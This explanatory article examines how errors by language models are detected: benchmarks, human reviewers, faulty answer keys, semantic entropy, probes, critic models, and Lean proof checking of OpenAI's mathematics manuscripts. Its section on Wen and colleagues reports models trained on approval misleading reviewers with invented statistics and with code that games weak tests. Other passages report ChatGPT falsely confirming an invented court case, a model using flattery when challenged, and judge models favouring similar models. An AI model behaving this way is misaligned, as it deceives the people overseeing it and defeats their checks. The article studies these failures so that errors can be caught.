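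Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

The hallucination rate can mislead on its own, because a system that declines every question has a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the new version, 4%, but its overall score is no higher than 46, which means it answers no more than about 48% of the questions correctly. In the Artificial Analysis results from earlier in 2026, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, but was not among the leaders on accuracy or overall score.

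Newer models from the leading companies tend to give fewer wrong answers, partly because they answer more questions correctly and partly because they decline to answer more often. The balance between the two varies by company. Declining also makes a failure easier to notice, because the user can see that the model hasn't answered, whereas a false answer gives no sign that it is wrong.

Models still make many errors on hard questions. When Fable 5.1 gives a full answer in the new version of the test, it is wrong about a quarter of the time, compared with about 7% for Carbon. Artificial Analysis deliberately chose difficult questions, so people asking about everyday subjects should see fewer errors.

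### Answers with and without search

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience are closed-book tests, which measure what a model can produce from its weights alone. Many chatbots can also search the web and add passages from the pages they find to the model's input, where attention can draw on them like any other tokens. The model can then give a birthday that never appeared in its training data if one of the passages contains it.

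Search therefore removes many of the errors that Kalai and colleagues attribute to missing facts. OpenAI said in August 2025 that, with web search enabled, GPT-5's answers to typical ChatGPT requests were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. Because both models could search, this figure measures the improvement from one model to the other rather than the benefit of search.

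Chatbots do not always search when they should. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each either did not or could not search, and made up an expansion, such as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still rewards a guess, and that search may not help with tasks such as counting letters.

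Search can also introduce new errors. The system may retrieve an outdated or unreliable page, the model may misread a good one, or the answer may cite a page that does not support it. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. The assistants have changed since then. The figures are also not comparable with closed-book test results, because they cover broader categories than right and wrong answers.

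When an answer cites sources, readers can check it against them, as they can check a translation against the original text. But a link can also make a wrong answer look more trustworthy, and readers will discover the error only if they open the page and compare it with the answer.

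## Whether people notice language models' errors

A wrong answer does less harm if the reader notices the error. Researchers have tested how often readers do by showing people answers from language models and asking which are right.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied how models fail and how well people spot the failures. They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open research project. Some of the models had only learned to predict text, and the rest had further training, such as on following instructions or on human feedback.

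The models worked on five kinds of task. They added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a certain distance of another, answered multiple-choice science questions, and reorganised information, for instance by listing a patient's medicines in alphabetical order. Each question came in 15 phrasings. The researchers took these from sources such as textbooks, exams and websites, or modelled them on such sources. A program sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The avoidant group included refusals, admissions of not knowing, and text that did not answer the question.

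Zhou and colleagues then calculated how many of a model's failures were wrong answers:

share of failures that are wrong answers = incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

Invented counts for 1,000 questions show how this works:

| Model | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Share of failures that are wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 500 | 200 | 200/700 = 29% |
| B | 600 | 40 | 360 | 360/400 = 90% |
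| C | 900 | 10 | 90 | 90/100 = 90% |

Model B answers twice as many questions correctly as model A, but also gives 160 more wrong answers. Model C has the same ratio as B but only a quarter as many wrong answers. The ratio therefore describes what a model's failures look like and doesn't measure how common they are.

### Fewer visible failures

In the actual results, larger models and models with further training gave more correct answers and avoided fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. Among the models without further training, larger ones gave more wrong answers, and the ratio rose steeply with size. The models with further training gave many more wrong answers than the others. Models made more errors on harder questions but rarely avoided them much more often.

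Much of the early models' avoidance, however, was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than a sign of caution. When later models avoided a question, they were more likely to output a statement such as "I don't know". Further training therefore mostly replaced obvious failures with plausible wrong answers. The previous section described some of the incentives for such answers.

Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by asking people how hard they expected questions to be and converting the results to a scale from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and a 16-letter anagram scored 97. The models did better on questions that people considered easy but still got some wrong. Every LLaMA model answered fewer than 60% of even the easiest questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was almost perfect on the easier science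 ones. These results partly support Schneier's observation that a supervisor cannot predict where a language model will make mistakes. Difficulty helped predict errors, but answers to easy questions still needed checking.

In a second survey, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*, participants typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers as right. They did well only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are quick to check. They could recognise hard questions, but did not reject more of the answers to those questions.

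The difference between tasks is good evidence that errors are harder to spot when answers take longer to check. The paper's main results also show that fewer failures were obvious. But they group participants' judgements by difficulty, not by model, so they don't show that people had become worse at spotting wrong answers from newer models.

### Do the findings apply to newer models?

Most of the participants were not experts, and the study did not include models that used tools or wrote out their reasoning before answering. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected reactions from other researchers. Andreas Kaltenbrunner said that tasks such as anagrams are particularly hard for language models and that few people use the models for such tasks. Pablo Haya Coll tried some of the paper's examples on o1-preview, an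 early reasoning model from OpenAI, and found that it did significantly better on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

When newer models arrived, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples of their errors. In one, o1-preview correctly unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". In others, OpenAI's reasoning models worked on very difficult tasks for 50 to more than 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer. The examples show that such errors still occurred, but not how often, because the researchers selected them.

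Results from 2026 suggest that developers can reverse the decline in avoidance. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is almost the same ratio that Zhou and colleagues used. The October 2026 results in the previous section imply a rate of about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The two tests use different questions, so these figures do not measure the change since 2023, but they show that not all leading models still tend to answer almost everything.

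Newer models can still fail unpredictably. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models still followed an instruction when the wording of a request changed slightly. For instructions about word count, GPT-5 scored 96% on the ordinary test and 88% on a stricter measure that used ten versions of each request. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, fell from 83% to 40%.

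A model's difficulty ratings may be a poor guide to which of its answers need checking. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models rated the very hardest problems as hard, but otherwise their ratings had little connection with their success. Adding a red herring to the problems lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, and the drop was largest on problems the models had rated easy.

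Checking only the beginning of an answer may not help either. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reports that larger models start their answers with better knowledge than smaller ones but deteriorate faster as the answer continues. This single-author preprint compares models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights and does not cover the largest commercial models.

### How training on approval affected reviewers

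To test whether wrong answers have become more convincing, researchers need to compare the same model's answers before and after a change. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for training on human approval, using two models with about 7 billion weights each. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems.

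The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model on the judgements of evaluators who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit. They trained another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train the programming model this way, so they rewarded it whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This imitated the reviewers in a pilot study, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

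Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. None of them knew whether an answer came from the original model or the trained one, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and training | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
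|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluators' judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but reviewers approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first experiment, reviewers made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin to choose between the two answers.

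The study is strong evidence that more convincing output can make errors harder to detect, because other explanations for the increase in accepted errors do not fit the results. Harder tasks cannot explain the increase, because the right-hand column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Rarer errors cannot explain it either, since accuracy barely changed. Reviewers also put in at least as much effort after training. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

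Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and then recommended the other, or supported its choice with irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and some contained convincing invented statistics. The programming model, after training, made fewer of the common mistakes that reviewers looked for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

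The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. Reviewers could see all the code but had trouble following it, so they relied more on their tests. This difficulty in reading the code may have contributed to the missed errors. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect faulty programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had almost perfectly detected flaws deliberately planted in another model, but theirs did little better than guessing.

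When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of approval, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled reviewers much less often. The problem was therefore what the training rewarded, not the training procedure.

The time limits probably made the reviewers' task harder than it would be in much real work. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so reviewers with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The study also used small models and only two tasks, and its reward for programs was much cruder than one a careful developer would use. It shows that training can increase approval without increasing accuracy, but not how strong this effect is in commercial models.

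### Experts who check models' work

Specialists can do much better, especially if they have the relevant information in front of them. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a trial in which nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected heart muscle disease, with and without advice from AMIE, an experimental medical model. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, the cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. The researchers concluded that the cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations, and that assessments made with AMIE's help contained fewer errors overall.

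The cardiologists described many of the hallucinations as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex or mentioning a feature not in the scan report. A doctor with the patient's records could check such claims quickly. But the 6.5% figure includes only the hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed and considered significant.

AMIE corrected itself when the cardiologists asked about a hallucination, but other models may defend their mistakes. When consultants in a Harvard study challenged a model's answers, it responded with flattery and other persuasive techniques, Axios reports. Asking a model to check its own answer therefore doesn't replace looking at the evidence.

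Specialists can also find information that a model has left out. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical-care physicians reviewed a model's recommendations for 20 patients who needed help with breathing. They found incorrect statements in three cases and clinically important omissions in six. The physicians agreed with only 65% of the recommendations, although 95% followed medical guidelines, so checking against the guidelines alone would have missed many of their objections.

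Human review also seems to help with research. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 200 social science projects. In half of them, the model worked without supervision. In the other half, fixed code processed the data and calculated the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. Independent experts found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised projects and 16% of the supervised ones.

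The fixed code prevented some errors before anyone could notice them, so human review does not explain all of the improvement. A smaller follow-up experiment suggested that both changes helped. The experts also judged that 35% of the supervised projects lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect. That is more than twice the 16% with critical failures, so the count of critical failures evidently leaves out some weak research designs.

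Reviewers can also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it evidently did not make full use of its correct answers.

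A review by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, covered 106 experiments with people and AI systems. People with AI help usually did better than people without it, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### Invented citations in court

Court records, like engineers' records of software failures, mostly contain errors that somebody caught. In 2023 lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca, cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it replied that it was. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court. The judge fined Mata's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

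Many similar cases followed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court cases involving material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. It is unclear how much of the increase came from lawyers using AI more often and how much from judges and opponents checking more carefully.

An invented citation in a legal brief is unusually easy to expose. Anyone with access to a legal database can search for the decision in a minute or two, and the opposing lawyers have a strong reason to do so. Someone has to read a real decision to find out that it does not support the argument. If the brief leaves out the client's best argument, only a lawyer who knows the subject will notice, and an opponent who notices has no reason to mention it.

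In a hypothetical set of 1,000 briefs written with AI, 20 contain an invented citation and 100 leave out an important argument. If courts discover 18 of the invented citations and 5 of the omissions, the public record will contain more than three times as many invented citations as omissions, even though omissions are five times as common. The number of known cases is a minimum for each kind of error, and is weak evidence of which kind is most common.

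Similar errors have appeared in journalism. Axios reports that The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI. It also reports that a technology reporter lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI tool had made up. A quotation is easy to check because the person quoted can say whether it is genuine.

Exaggerated conclusions are much less likely to cause a scandal. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a study of almost 5,000 chatbot summaries of research. Many summaries made broader claims than the original articles, and ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse than older models. A reader would have to open the original article to find the exaggeration.

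### When people trust a system too much

Even experts may accept a wrong answer from an AI system that they could have recognised as wrong on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting how suspicious each image was. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

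| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions did not come from a language model, and they were wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate. The experiment shows that people can trust a system too much even when its errors are common, but it did not test how much more often they would miss an error if errors were rare.

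These radiologists may have done worse than the cardiologists partly because judging an ambiguous image is harder than comparing a statement with a patient's records. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to verify. It also reports that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. This suggests that making a system less opaque will not always help people notice its errors.

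*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a hospital trial of a chatbot that prepared information for specialists. Notes from consultations with and without the chatbot were almost impossible to tell apart, so the doctors had apparently not copied its text directly. The comparison did not test whether they noticed its mistakes.

### How reliable systems reduce vigilance

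Psychologists studied how reliable machines affect people's attention long before large language models existed. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The system sometimes missed a fault, and the volunteers had to catch it. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low.

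The volunteers did much better when monitoring the engines was their only task, so competing work was part of the problem. A professional who checks an AI draft between other duties is more like the busy volunteers. Surprisingly, among volunteers whose system had constant reliability, those with the less reliable system did not do much better than those with the more reliable one. But in 2007, Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found that people monitored a system less well as it became more reliable. Similarly, in the visual search experiments described earlier, people missed more targets when targets were rare.

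Missed errors can also make a system seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a model gives a reviewer 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewer catches 20. Unless someone else reports the other 30, the model appears to be wrong 2% of the time instead of 5%. If the reviewer then checks less carefully and catches only 10 errors in the next 1,000 answers, the apparent error rate falls to 1% although the model has not improved, and the reviewer has even less reason to check.

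Managers may do little to interrupt this cycle. Axios reports on a March 2026 paper about service workers who did not check AI-generated text, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

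## Tests, answer keys and automatic checkers

People check slowly and lose focus, so AI developers leave much of the checking to programs. The most common automatic check is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. A program compares a model's answers with the key and counts every mismatch as an error by the model, even if the key is wrong. Wrong keys matter much more when models rarely fail than when they fail often, because they account for a larger share of the counted errors.

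Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, and every model loses the point on those. If *e* is a model's error rate on the sound questions, then:

apparent error rate = 0.05 + 0.95 × *e*

A weak model with an *e* of 40% appears to be wrong 43% of the time, and the faulty questions account for about 12% of those apparent errors. For a strong model with an *e* of 1%, the apparent error rate is about 6%, and the faulty questions account for 84% of it.

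### Cleaning old benchmarks by hand

When the best models score 90% to 95% on a benchmark, developers usually call it saturated, attribute the remaining errors to the answer key and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether errors in the key explained the wrong answers. They gave several leading models questions from fifteen popular benchmarks and examined by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the key where only the key was wrong and removed questions that were badly written.

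One question in SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the answer key lists 2. A question in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, mentions ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end.

| Benchmark | Faulty questions | Average errors per model, original | Average errors per model, cleaned | Errors due to faulty questions |
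|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 30 of 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 27 of 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 5 of 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The paper's introduction gives the share of faulty questions in GSM8K as 5%, but the paper's own counts come to 9%. Faulty questions caused more than half of the apparent errors on eight of the fourteen benchmarks where this comparison was possible.

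The remaining errors were genuine, and some were on very easy questions. Each of the 24 models got at least one of the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions and at least three of the 195 Winograd questions wrong. One Winograd question says that stirring coffee with a pen is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

Cleaning the benchmarks also revealed patterns in the errors. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded the number up to 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Three other models named the first event more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second.

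This method finds a faulty question only if a model's answer differs from the key, so it misses an ambiguous question when every model gives the key's answer. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Among 100 questions that experts from another project had already reviewed, Vendrow and colleagues found one where an expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The models they tested date from January 2025 or earlier, so the error counts don't show how many errors current models make.

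### Faults in harder tests

Harder benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real software projects. A model must solve each task by changing the code, and a program then runs tests based on the project's own solution. In 2024, software developers screened the tasks for faults.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a detail the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

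The research organisation Epoch AI found even more faults in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest section from 50 problems to 43. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected section. This suggests that the corrected answer key is mostly right, because a model is very unlikely to match a wrong answer in the key by chance on such problems.

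Few people can solve FrontierMath problems, so few can check the answer key, and errors in the benchmark were hard to find. Errors in a model's advanced work are hard to find for the same reason.

### Leaked test questions

Leaked questions make models look better than they are, whereas faulty keys usually make them look worse. Many benchmarks are on the web, where developers collect training text, so a model may learn the answers to a test before taking it. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems of a certain kind but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the problems on the test. Its score will be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, so its error rate will appear to be 32% when it would be 40% on new problems.

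OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training. If a test is also faulty, for example because it requires a function name missing from the problem description, a model that has memorized the original solution can pass while one that solves the problem properly may fail.

Leaks also affect tests of mathematical proof. On a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, Commelin and Rute (2024) discussed MiniF2F, a set of competition problems for programs that write proofs. Rute thought the problems had probably leaked and worried that developers were adapting their training data to this one test.

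Researchers can estimate the effect of leaks by writing new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on them than on the originals, but the leading models scored about the same on both. Keeping a test private prevents most leaks, but then fewer people can notice mistakes in the key.

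### Asking the same question ten times

A benchmark estimates how often a model is wrong, but it cannot show whether a particular answer is wrong. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature, 2024), Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen and colleagues proposed a check that can help with this and needs no answer key. A model that lacks the information to answer a question will often give a different answer each time it is asked, so the method samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings vary.

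A language model first compares the answers in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" belong together, although the words differ. If *p* is the share of the answers in a group, the simplest version of the calculation, summed over all the groups, is:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × ln(*p*)

Suppose someone asks four different models for the capital of Australia ten times each:

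| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Canberra ten times | 0 |
| Canberra seven times, Sydney twice, Melbourne once | 0.80 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |
| Sydney ten times | 0 |

For the second model, the three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. A system could warn users whenever the total exceeds a threshold such as 0.5.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with six models on five sets of questions. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Without the grouping by meaning, the figure was 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

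The last row of the table shows a kind of error the method cannot detect. A model that has learned a false answer and repeats it every time gets the same score as a model that is always right. Farquhar and colleagues stated this limit, saying they wanted to detect arbitrary errors, not errors a model makes consistently because of faulty training data.

Models often repeat their errors. About a third to two thirds of each model's wrong answers remained after the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried. The models that usually named the first event when asked for the second would probably also pass a consistency check on many of those questions.

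Models can fail practical tasks inconsistently or in the same way every time. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had twelve models extract details of the 60 questions in a medical exam, three times each. Gemini 3.5 Flash got every detail right in one run and declined the task in the other two, so repeating the task exposed its unreliability. Qwen 3.7 stopped after five questions in all three runs. Comparing its runs would not have revealed this failure, but it was obvious that 55 questions were missing.

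### Probing a model's internal activity

A model can give a false answer even if its internal activity contains information about the right one, for instance because its training rewarded it for repeating a common misconception. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to extract that information with a probe, a small formula that turns the model's internal activity into a probability.

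They took yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe calculates a probability *p*⁺ that the "yes" version is true and a probability *p*⁻ that the "no" version is true. Nobody tells it which version is right. Training adjusts the probe to reduce this penalty:

penalty = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)²

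The first part is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second part prevents the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Its advantage was larger when Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the model UnifiedQA by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed about the same, at 82.1% before and 83.8% after.

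The result suggests that reading a model's internal activity can reveal some errors that its answers alone do not. But the probe was wrong almost three times in ten, and the penalty it minimises does not measure truth. Any feature that reliably differs between the two versions of a question would also produce a low penalty. In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues added an irrelevant word, either "banana" or "shed", to the end of such statements at random, and the probe often learned to detect the word instead of whether the statement was true.

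A probe also cannot correct a model that has learned something false, because the internal activity will reflect the false information. Probes do not work on every task either, as Wen and colleagues found with faulty programs. Probing requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give their customers.

### Models that criticise other models

Another approach is to train one model to find mistakes in another model's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained an early example, CriticGPT, whose critiques helped people review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it. The researchers could then check whether the critic mentioned a known bug. Contractors also compared critiques of the same code, and the critic learned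 to write the kind they preferred.

Contractors preferred the critic's comments on ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Most of these examples were not code, although the critic had been trained on code.

The critic's main weakness was that it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it found about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

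False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a critic catches 80% of wrong answers but also flags 10% of right ones. In every 1,000 answers, this would produce:

| Wrong answers | Errors caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The critic is equally good in all three cases, but 93% of its alarms are false when it checks the best system. A reviewer may then start to ignore the alarms, including the real ones.

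### Errors that models share

A second model is most useful as a checker if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong. A checker that misses 20% of errors leaves 10 of them. If the checker makes many of the same mistakes as the model and so misses 60%, it leaves 30. Adding a checker that independently misses 20% would reduce those 30 errors to 6, but a second copy of the same checker would miss most of them again.

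In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

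*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. It reported that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The judging result is closer to what a checker does, because the judges were evaluating another model's answers, not only answering questions.

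Some of the apparent similarity between models' errors may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, researchers will count this as a shared error. One wrong option may also be more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. But models can also agree on mistakes outside multiple-choice tests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the examiner had labelled each exam question with how well students should know the material. For one question, four of the twelve models replaced this label with one of their own. Comparing these models might not have exposed the change.

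There is good evidence that strong models share errors, but weaker evidence on how many errors checkers miss as a result. A model may detect a mistake in work it didn't produce even if it would have made the same mistake itself, particularly if checking the answer is easier than producing it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The automatic checks described so far can only show that an error is more or less likely, but a proof checker can establish that every step of a mathematical proof is valid. In Lean, a widely used programming language for writing proofs, a small program verifies that each step follows from axioms or from results already proved. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry", but anyone can search the proof for that word.

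This check works regardless of how persuasive the wording is, how rare errors are, or whether anyone understands the neural network that wrote the proof. It also makes a very slow task fast, so it is the strongest evidence that errors have become easier to find.

Proof checkers existed long before large language models, but people had to translate proofs into formal language by hand. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After several years, the reviewers said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his collaborators then spent more than a decade producing a version that a computer could check, and finished in 2014.

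Language models can now do this translation much faster. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. The company said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

Without formal checking, even experts can take a long time to judge such work. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's answers to First Proof, a set of ten research problems chosen by mathematicians. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five answers were likely correct, but had changed its mind about one it had been confident in, according to Digital Watch's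 *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. On a second set of problems in June, the best model got "six or seven" of ten basically right, according to Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026).

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results, this time with a Lean proof of each. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no "sorry", the Lean keyword that stands in for a missing proof, so no step had been left out. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and formal proofs, although its model generated the arguments.

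### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some results without formal proofs might contain errors.

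The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. The blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) adds that the three were among the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Lean would have rejected a step made invalid by a wrong sign.

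OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited an internal audit.

The withdrawn and revised manuscripts add up to 17, or 2.4% of the total. This is a minimum, because nobody has reviewed all the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he was mainly concerned about the results that had no Lean proof, which were more than half.

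Other mathematicians had trouble reading the manuscripts at all. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A mathematician at Monash University asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, and the model labeled it a serious hallucination, according to Superinteressante's *"Matematicalipse"?*. The result could still be right, since critic models also raise false alarms, and a reader who could not follow the manuscript would have no easy way to tell whether this was one.

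The release supports the view that proof checking makes errors easier to find, but it is not a controlled comparison. OpenAI may have formalised the simpler or more reliable results first. It is also unclear how many of the 14 revised manuscripts had Lean proofs.

The published results are not a fair sample of the model's work either. It attempted about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland argued that OpenAI should publish the ones it failed to solve. Without them, nobody can work out how often the model produces a convincing but false proof.

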